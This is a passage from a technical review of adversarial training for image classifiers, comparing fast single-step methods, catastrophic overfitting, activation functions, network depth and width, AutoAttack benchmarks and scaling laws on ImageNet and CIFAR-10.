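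Even the untargeted figures may be too high. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues also ran an attack that tries every wrong class in turn. It lowered the accuracy of a plain PGD network from 55.3% to 49.8% and that of a local linearity network from 55.0% to 52.8%, which put the local linearity network ahead. They left this attack out for ImageNet because they estimated that, with 1,000 classes, it could take several days on 50 GPUs.

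### Local linearity regularization

Qin and colleagues designed the method behind the 47% result to directly make the loss linear around each image. They based it on how the number of PGD steps used in training affected networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Networks trained with one or two steps had a strongly curved loss around each image and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, while those trained with four or more had a nearly linear loss and about 46% accuracy.

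For a perturbation δ, the error of a straight-line prediction of the loss is

g(δ) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

Let γ be the largest value of g within the budget, and δ* the perturbation that produces it. The new training loss is

L(x) + λ · γ + μ · | δ* · ∇ₓL(x) |

where λ and μ are weights chosen by experiment. The justification is an inequality that holds for every permitted δ:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇ₓL(x) | + γ

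If the slope and the curvature are both small, no permitted change can raise the loss much.

The single-pixel loss that illustrated the degenerate minimum, L(d) = 0.1 + d + 2.5d² − 3d³, has a slope of 1 at d = 0, so a straight-line approximation from that point gives a loss of −0.9 at d = −1. The actual loss there is 4.6. The error of 5.5 is the largest in the range, so γ = 5.5, which penalizes the network heavily for the adversarial image that FGSM misses.

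Finding δ* requires a separate, short search. On CIFAR-10, two search steps gave 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for ordinary adversarial training with two steps. One search step gave only 1.6%. The slope term mattered more on ImageNet, where removing it lowered accuracy under untargeted attack from 47.0% to 41.3%.

On 128 of Google's TPU cores, training at ε = 4 took 7 hours with two search steps, compared with 36 hours for plain adversarial training with 30 PGD steps. This is the reported fivefold speed-up, but ε = 4 may require far fewer than 30 steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, plain training with four steps was almost as robust as with sixteen (45.9% and 46.1%). Four-step training needs 5 forward-backward passes per update, compared with 31 for 30-step training, so a baseline with fewer steps could have removed most of the speed advantage. Qin and colleagues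 reported no such baseline for ImageNet.

### Free adversarial training

A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. PGD training uses only one of them each time, and the method that Shafahi and colleagues called "free" adversarial training uses both. For each minibatch, the program does the following:

1. It adds the current perturbation to the images, beginning with the one left over from the previous minibatch.
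2. It runs one forward and one backward pass and keeps both gradients.
3. It updates the weights with one gradient, moves the perturbation by ε in the direction of the other's sign, and cuts the result back to the allowed range.
4. It repeats these steps on the same images, m times in all.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 4, a 92-epoch schedule is cut to 23 epochs. The perturbation is slightly out of date because the program computes it before the latest weight update.

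Shafahi and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 GPUs. That is less than 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 7,200 for Kannan and colleagues' Inception v3 on the same type of GPU. The 40% accuracy they highlight is for untargeted attacks at ε = 2, an eighth of the perturbation limit in the earlier experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 2.

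| Training | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 0.04 |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2 | 36.3 |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6 | 41.9 |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1 | 40.0 |

Increasing the repetition beyond m = 4 lowered both accuracies. Increasing the attack from 50 steps to 100 made almost no difference, so too few attack steps do not explain the robustness.

At ε = 4, a ResNet-50 trained with the free method was less robust than one trained on two-step PGD, with 31.8% accuracy under a PGD-100 attack compared with 36.3%. The PGD-trained model also had 3.9 points more clean accuracy, but took about 3.5 times as long to train.

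Depth closed most of that gap. With m = 4 and ε = 4, the results in percent were as follows.

| Network | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 31.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.4 | 36.0 |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.2 points from 50 to 152 layers, or about 2.6 points per doubling of depth. Xie and Yuille's networks had gained about 2.2 points per doubling at ε = 16. The similar gains are encouraging because Shafahi and colleagues used a different training method, a smaller budget and untargeted attacks. These differences remove two of the main reservations about the earlier result for this range of depths. However, Shafahi and colleagues didn't test networks as deep as 638 layers, and they also had only one network at each depth.

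Clean accuracy also rose by 4.2 points. With ordinary training, He and colleagues had gained only 1.4 points over the same range, so adversarially trained networks again benefited more from extra layers. If robust accuracy had grown only in proportion to clean accuracy, it would have gained 2.2 points. It gained two points more than that, which suggests that the deeper networks also lost a smaller share of their correct answers to the attack. Xie and Yuille's results had shown little sign of this.

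### Single-step training with a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM, which earlier researchers had abandoned as too weak for training. For each image, their program draws a random perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most ε. It computes the gradient at that point, takes a step of 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the total change to each pixel value to between −ε and ε. It then updates the weights using the resulting image.

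With ε = 4, the step is 5, and a red value of 120 must stay between 116 and 124. Suppose the attack starts it at 121.7. If the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 126.7, which is then clipped to 124. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 116.7, which is within the range.

Each update needs two forward-backward passes, compared with one for free training, but the network needed far fewer updates. Wong and colleagues borrowed techniques from a competition for fast training: a learning rate that rises and falls during training, lower-precision arithmetic, and smaller images in the early epochs. With these techniques, training a ResNet-50 took 15 epochs, or 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer GPUs. Free training on the same machine took 52 hours, or 39 with the lower-precision arithmetic. The following percentages are accuracies under a 50-step untargeted PGD attack with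 ten random restarts.

| Training | ε | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 60.9 | 43.4 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2 | 64.4 | 43.3 |
| Fast | 4 | 55.5 | 30.2 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4 | 60.4 | 31.1 |

The fast networks were about as robust as the free ones, but their clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower. Attacking with ten restarts instead of one lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.14 points, which is some evidence against gradient masking. Better evidence comes from MNIST networks small enough to verify exactly. At ε of about 26, verification proved that 96.8% of digits would be classified correctly under every permitted change after fast training, and 96.7% after PGD training.

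Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results only partly support their conclusion that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. At ε = 8, their method reached 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, matching the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' original network. Seven-step PGD training with the same competition techniques reached 50.7% in 69 minutes.

### Why it can work when the 2016 method failed

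When the attack starts from a random point, training can no longer make it fail just by curving the loss around the clean image, as happened with Inception v3. Wong and colleagues showed how much the starting point and step size matter by training five networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single-step attack at ε = 8.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
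| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8 | 86.0 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random | 16 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

The smaller perturbations on ImageNet probably helped as well, since the loss is closer to linear over a short distance. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10 even plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6. The random start extended this only to ε = 9, and at ε = 10 robust accuracy was 0%. Kurakin and colleagues used perturbations of up to 16 and trained for 187 passes through the data instead of 15, which gave their network more time to learn to defeat the attack without becoming robust. Wong and colleagues reported no ImageNet run without the random start, so its contribution at ε = 2 and ε = 4 is unknown.

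### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also work well at first and then collapse, as in the CIFAR-10 run that Pan tracked. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They suggested running a five-step PGD attack on one training minibatch after each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. Early stopping improved the two failed networks in the table above, but only to 38.9% and 40.4%.

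They blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the training attacks. FGSM from a clean image changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, so the network may become robust only to changes of that size. A random start also produces smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD attacks with the final perturbations pushed to −ε or ε. The networks kept 50.6% accuracy, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so varied perturbation values were not necessary. Free training is another counterexample. Its perturbation starts at zero and moves in steps of ε, so it takes only the values −ε, 0 and ε, yet it still produces robust networks at moderate budgets.

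Their own explanation was that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the perturbation's length is about 7.1, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. Training with plain FGSM and a step of 7, without randomness, gave 45.4% accuracy with early stopping. The random-start method gave 45.6%, and plain FGSM with a step of 8 gave 36.4%.

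*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) challenged this explanation. Its method, N-FGSM, draws the random start from twice the usual range and does not clip the result to the budget. If the noise and the step are unrelated, the typical change at ε = 8 is about 12, well above that of both earlier methods. Yet N-FGSM avoided collapse at large budgets where the shorter perturbations had failed, so length alone cannot be the cause. Both groups agreed that a collapsed network has a strongly curved loss around its images.

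Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced collapse in a network with only one convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that a single filter could make the loss highly curved. Excess capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why single-step training failed on Inception v3.

### Work on the collapse in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have looked for warning signs. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, compared the gradient at the attack's starting point with the gradient at its end. The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already runs a backward pass on the attacked image. In a CIFAR-10 run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 minibatches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan found a longer warning period of 200 to 300 minibatches using the angle between the training attack and a PGD attack. A check at the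 end of each epoch would easily miss either warning.

Teymourian and colleagues also found that a collapsed network resists FGSM only at certain step sizes. One trained at ε = 8 did well against a step of 6 but badly against a step of 2. They called this epsilon overfitting and proposed a method that shortens the attack's step when the loss becomes curved and varies the step from pixel to pixel. On a medical image dataset, removing the adjustment for curvature lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the variation between pixels lowered it by only 0.2 points.

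They tested the method at ε = 8 on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using an 18-layer network, much smaller than ResNet-152. Plain FGSM training reached 16.0% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM reached 49.4% and 15.5%, and the new method reached 57.3% and 18.6%.

Pan tried to reverse the collapse instead. The program switches back to the running average of the weights when accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. On CIFAR-10, the underlying method collapsed in two of four runs without this rule. None of the four runs with the rule collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the switch by an epoch, and the network ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The rule did not rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually lost their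 robustness too. Pan notes that four successful runs are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

Researchers still disagree about what the network learns when it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response. Both descriptions could be true, since a network that can identify the label from the attack's pattern has less need for features of the object. So far, the loss of shared features has only been shown to correlate with collapse, whereas Zhao and colleagues prevented a collapse by discouraging class-specific patterns.

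The best single-step methods come close to multi-step training on small images. Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same networks and schedules. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the strongest single-step method reached 50.1% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with weight averaging, and took less than half the training time. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues averaged 43.1% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

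The single-step method that led on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.2% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 19.8% for PGD training with weight averaging and 19.9% for another single-step method. Pan and Yao did not test any of the methods on full ImageNet.

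## Depth compared with width, resolution and activation function (2020 onward)

The residual networks of 152 to 638 layers all had the same width, so they could not show whether depth was the best use of the extra computation. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested this on ImageNet in *Smooth Adversarial Training* by separately increasing a ResNet-50's depth, width and image resolution. They also found that changing its activation function raised robust accuracy more than tripling its depth did.

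### The kink in ReLU

Residual networks normally use an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative weighted sums into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. Its slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's weighted sum is −0.01, no gradient passes through the unit, even though an increase of 0.02 would switch it on. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to make the attacked images and then to update the weights. Xie and colleagues suspected that the jump in slope harmed both steps.

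They tested this with a smooth approximation of ReLU:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)), with slope 1 / (1 + exp(−αx))

With α = 10, the slope is 0.475 at −0.01 and 0.525 at +0.01, and far from zero the function is almost identical to ReLU. At first the researchers used the smooth slope only to compute gradients, while the network still computed its outputs with ReLU. They trained each ResNet-50 for 100 epochs on single-step attacks with a random start at ε = 4, then tested it with PGD-200 at the same budget. Accuracies are in percent.

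| Smooth slope used for | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| making attacked images | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| updating weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

More computation improved robustness less than better gradients did. Training the ReLU network on two-step attacks raised its robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and training it for twice as long lowered its robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

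Using the smooth function for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. The best replacement for ReLU was SiLU, x / (1 + exp(−x)), which gave 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 9.3 points higher than ReLU's, with the same network size, training data and number of training passes.

SiLU also differs from ReLU because it gives small negative outputs for negative inputs. To check whether this mattered, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that stays at zero for all negative inputs. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy, so smoothness alone can account for 7.3 of the 9.3 points. They also tested ELU, whose slope jumps at zero unless its parameter α equals 1. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at α = 1 to 33.2% at α = 2, which is about the ReLU level. A version with no jump at any α lost at most 0.5 points over the same range.

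The test attack uses gradients, so changing the activation function could also affect the attack. The SiLU network's accuracy fell only from 43.7% under PGD-10 to 42.3% under PGD-200, so there is little sign that SiLU merely slowed the attack. If ReLU's kink also hindered the test attack, the ReLU network's 33.0% would be an overestimate and the real gain from SiLU would be larger.

Smooth activation functions help less reliably on small images. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, some raised accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU lowered it. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared activation functions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, tuning the training settings for each function. With a standard training schedule, ReLU usually did at least as well as the smooth functions. SiLU outperformed ReLU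 on CIFAR-10 when training was longer and used weight averaging. The 9.3-point gain came from one ImageNet training recipe, and other recipes may gain less.

### Three ways to enlarge a ResNet-50

Xie and colleagues enlarged the network while keeping the data, the training attack and the number of epochs fixed, so computation grew with network size. They reported ReLU results for only some of the networks. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 4.

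| Network | Clean, SiLU | PGD-200, SiLU | PGD-200, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 72.9 | 45.5 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 73.9 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| ResNeXt-50, 2 times wider | 71.2 | 42.5 | – |
| ResNeXt-50, 4 times wider | 73.6 | 45.1 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-50 with 299×299 images | 70.9 | 43.8 | – |
| ResNet-50 with 380×380 images | 71.6 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| 3 times deeper, 4 times wider, 380×380 images | 78.2 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

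Depth had the largest separate effect, but most of the gain came from the first added layers. With SiLU, the first 51 extra layers added 3.2 points and the next 51 added 0.5.

The width labels are a poor guide to model size, because a ResNeXt splits the middle convolution of each block into 32 parallel groups, which reduces the number of weights. An early block has 69,632 convolution weights in ResNet-50, 70,144 in the ResNeXt labelled 2 times wider, and 149,504 in the one labelled 4 times wider. The narrower ResNeXt was no larger than ResNet-50 overall, which may be why it gained only 0.2 points. The wider one has about 48 million parameters, compared with 45 million for ResNet-101 and 60 million for ResNet-152. Its robust accuracy was 0.4 points below that of ResNet-101, so with SiLU, depth and width gave similar gains for similar numbers of parameters.

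Higher resolution raised both clean and robust accuracy, although many researchers had expected it to reduce robustness because it gives the attacker more pixels to change. Images of 380×380 pixels need 2.9 times as much computation as images of 224×224, close to the increase for ResNet-152. With SiLU, the larger images improved robustness about half as much as the extra depth did.

Depth was one of several useful ways to enlarge the network. With SiLU, increasing depth, width and resolution together added 8.9 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains (8.3). With ReLU, none of the three changes alone brought ResNet-50 up to the 42.3% it reached with SiLU at its original size.

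In the EfficientNets, which also grow in all three dimensions, robust accuracy rose from 37.6% in the smallest, B0, to 57.0% in B7 and 58.0% in L1, the largest network in the study. Xie and colleagues then trained L1 for twice as many epochs with stronger regularization, early stopping and weight averaging, and it reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% robust accuracy under PGD-200 at ε = 4.

The best earlier result was 47.0%, from the ResNet-152 trained with local linearity regularization, which also had a smooth activation function. The two figures were measured with different attacks, so the 11.6-point difference is only approximate. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points for L1 and by 7.1 points for ResNet-50 with SiLU.

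### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Different attacks make results hard to compare, and since 2020 researchers have largely settled on AutoAttack as a common test. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, list its four parts:

- A version of PGD that raises the usual loss and adjusts its own step size, taking smaller steps when progress stalls.
- The same attack aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on the gap between the true and target logits. It divides this gap by the spread of the highest logits, so a network cannot weaken the attack by scaling all its logits up or down.
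- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks, and an attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. Singh and colleagues found that the second attack alone usually gives an accuracy within one or two percentage points of the full test.

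AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses it as the standard test but also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a figure Bunzel also lists in *VanillaBench*. The network's designers had added an operation after training, and an attack adapted to that operation lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, moving the network from first place to second.

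For ImageNet, RobustBench uses ε = 4 and 5,000 selected validation images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

### Deep, narrow networks at equal computation

Comparing depth with width fairly requires holding computation fixed. Huang and colleagues did this with wide residual networks on small images at ε = 8. These networks have three groups of residual blocks. A group's depth D is its number of blocks, and its width W is a widening factor, which multiplies a standard number of filters. For several computation budgets, they varied the depth share

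r = ΣD / (ΣD + ΣW)

between 0.3 and 0.95, adding blocks while narrowing them so that the amount of computation stayed the same. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose until r was about 0.7 and then fell quickly. This is the 7:3 ratio of depth to width that they recommend.

The ratio compares total blocks with total widening factors, not layers with filters. The smallest recommended network has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, which gives 35 to 15. If the designers of wide residual networks had chosen a standard filter count twice as large, the widening factors would be half as large and the same network would have a ratio of about 82:18. The ratio is therefore a rule for one family of networks and does not apply directly to ResNet-152.

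WRN-70-16, a common large network for this task, has 33 blocks with a widening factor of 16 throughout. The recommended network has 35 blocks but about one fourteenth as many parameters, and it was more robust. The improvement therefore came from making the network narrower, especially in the last group, and hardly at all from the two extra blocks.

Before searching for the ratio, Huang and colleagues trained 343 networks that differed in the number of blocks in each group and another 512 that differed in width. They found no substantial correlation between robustness and either total depth or total width. The distribution of blocks and filters across the groups mattered more. The most robust networks had fewer blocks and narrower layers in the last group than in the first two.

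The design of the blocks also mattered more than network size. Increasing a wide residual network from 36.5 million to 267 million parameters raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.8%. A network with 19.2 million parameters, redesigned blocks and the 7:3 ratio reached 54.4%. These figures are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most of the ImageNet results. But the images are only 32×32 pixels, and none of the networks in the depth tests had more than 70 layers.

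### Larger networks with one ImageNet recipe

Singh and colleagues provide the closest ImageNet comparison of depth and width. They trained three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modernized residual network, all on the same data for 50 epochs with the same two-step attack at ε = 4. Accuracies are in percent.

| ConvNeXt | Blocks | Filters in first group | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
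| Tiny | 18 | 96 | 28.6 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| Small | 36 | 96 | 50.3 | 74.1 | 52.4 |
| Base | 36 | 128 | 88.8 | 75.3 | 54.4 |

The small model differs from the tiny one only in depth, while the base model has as many blocks as the small one but is a third wider. Each step multiplies the number of parameters by about 1.8, but the added depth gained 4.9 points and the added width only 2.0.

This is better evidence for depth than most, but the order of the steps favours depth because width was added second, when gains may already have been shrinking. There is also only one network of each size. The base version has an extra convolution at its input, but the pattern was the same with the standard input layer, where the three networks scored 46.5%, 52.3% and 54.3%. Even the deepest of these ConvNeXts has fewer blocks than ResNet-152, so the comparison cannot show what happens at several hundred layers.

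Width can also bring large gains. Singh and colleagues list two residual networks from an earlier project, both trained for 100 epochs on three-step attacks. ResNet-50 scored 33.2% under AutoAttack, and a version with inner layers twice as wide scored 38.1%. The wider network had 2.8 times as many parameters.

Changes to training helped even more than size. For the tiny ConvNeXt with the standard input layer, Singh and colleagues made three changes in turn:

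| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, 50 epochs | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| From an ordinarily trained network | 69.4 | 41.6 |
| With heavy distortion and mixing of training images | 71.0 | 46.5 |
| For 300 epochs | 72.4 | 48.6 |

These changes added 11.5 points at a fixed size, while enlarging the same design from tiny to base added 7.8. The longer schedule used six times as much adversarial training but accounted for only 2.1 of the 11.5 points. In a depth experiment with a weak training recipe, a deeper network might therefore do better partly because it makes up for poor training.

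A weak training attack can also limit the benefit of a larger network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) tested three sizes of a transformer called XCiT. When both were trained on single-step attacks, the medium network reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the largest reached only 43.8%. The largest reached 47.6% with two-step attacks, so its advantage over the medium network came with a stronger training attack as well as a larger size.

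Raising the resolution only at test time still helped against small perturbations. Singh and colleagues trained their base ConvNeXt on 224×224 images and tested it on larger ones. Testing at 288×288 raised accuracy from 56.1% to 57.2% at ε = 4 but lowered it from 30.4% to 29.8% at ε = 8. At the larger ε, the extra pixels available to the attacker outweighed the gain in ordinary recognition. Xie and colleagues had tested resolution only at ε = 4, so their result may not hold at the ε = 16 used for the 638-layer network.

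### A thousand times more images

The experiments so far all used a fixed set of training images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the network size, the set of images and the length of training, using vision transformers of up to a billion parameters. To save computation, they trained first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 4. The image counts are for the first stage and include repeats.

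| Network | Training set | Images seen (millions) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | with ImageNet-21K | 256 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | with ImageNet-21K | 789 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | with ImageNet-21K | 789 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | with LAION-400M | 2,560 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
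| ViT-H | with DataComp-1B | 5,120 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Several pairs of rows differ in only one respect. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L on the same images added 2.2 points and took 3.4 times as much computation. Adding the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K gave ViT-L another 1.4 points with the same network and computation. Training for longer on that larger set added another 2.2 points and doubled the computation.

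ViT-H, the largest network in the table, was only 0.2 points better than ViT-L when both trained on ImageNet alone. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, its lead grew to 2.2 points. Neither comparison is perfectly controlled, since ViT-H trained on two-step attacks in the first stage and ViT-L on single-step ones, and in the second comparison ViT-H also started with smaller images. But the results suggest that enlarging an already large network adds little robustness when it trains on only ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The networks of 152 to 638 layers all trained on that number, so their gains might have been larger with more data.

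Vision transformers usually grow in depth and width together, so none of these comparisons isolates depth. Which design performed better also depended on the data. With ImageNet alone, a base-size ConvNeXt beat ViT-B by 1.7 points, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L beat a large ConvNeXt by 3.7 points.

The billion-parameter network, ViT-g, was trained on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. Most of these have no class label, so the network was trained to match each attacked picture to its caption. ViT-g reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4. When Wang and colleagues published it in 2024, the AutoAttack result was an ImageNet record, up from 59.6%. ViT-H, trained on the same pictures for the same number of steps, had the same clean accuracy and scored 69.8% under AutoAttack. The increase in size from ViT-H to ViT-g therefore accounts for only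 1.2 of the 11.4 points gained.

### Scaling laws and their limits

A scaling law predicts how results change as networks and datasets grow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial images. They varied the size of the network, the number of images and the quality of the images over a grid, so they could estimate each effect while holding the others fixed. For the best possible image quality, the law is

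loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the results.

According to this law, ten times as much computation is best spent on making the network about three times larger and training it on slightly more than three times as many images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained according to the law, reached 71.6% under AutoAttack. The previous best network had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% with the same training computation. The new network was deeper (82 layers instead of 70) and half as wide, which fits the advice from Huang and colleagues, but it also trained on more images.

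The formula has no separate term for depth, yet it accurately predicted results for networks of 28 to 82 layers, including on two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it. Within that range, the number of parameters seems to have mattered more than whether they came from depth or width. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the grid contained no two networks with different shapes and equal numbers of parameters.

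The law also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. To find out why, three of the researchers classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, which scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. Combined with the images that the network had classified correctly, their answers gave an average human accuracy of 90.5%. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some changes within the budget had turned one animal into another, so we shouldn't expect any classifier to give the original label. Three participants from the research team are too few to establish the human limit precisely, but the examples show that some of the missing accuracy is due to flaws in the test.

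Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report a much simpler trend across 36 vision models. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 13.4-point fall in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2-point fall. Larger models usually had more training data, so the researchers also fitted both factors together, which changed the estimates to 12.5 points for size and 0.5 for data. The models also differed in design and training method, so neither estimate isolates the effect of a single factor.

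These attacks include patterned masks, colour changes, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions of objects. Unlike PGD, they don't use the network's gradients or have to stay within a small ε. The 36 models had no adversarial training, except in a separate experiment with masks. A model can recognize a fox behind a patterned mask and still fail against a white-box attack, which fools ordinarily trained networks on almost every image. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.
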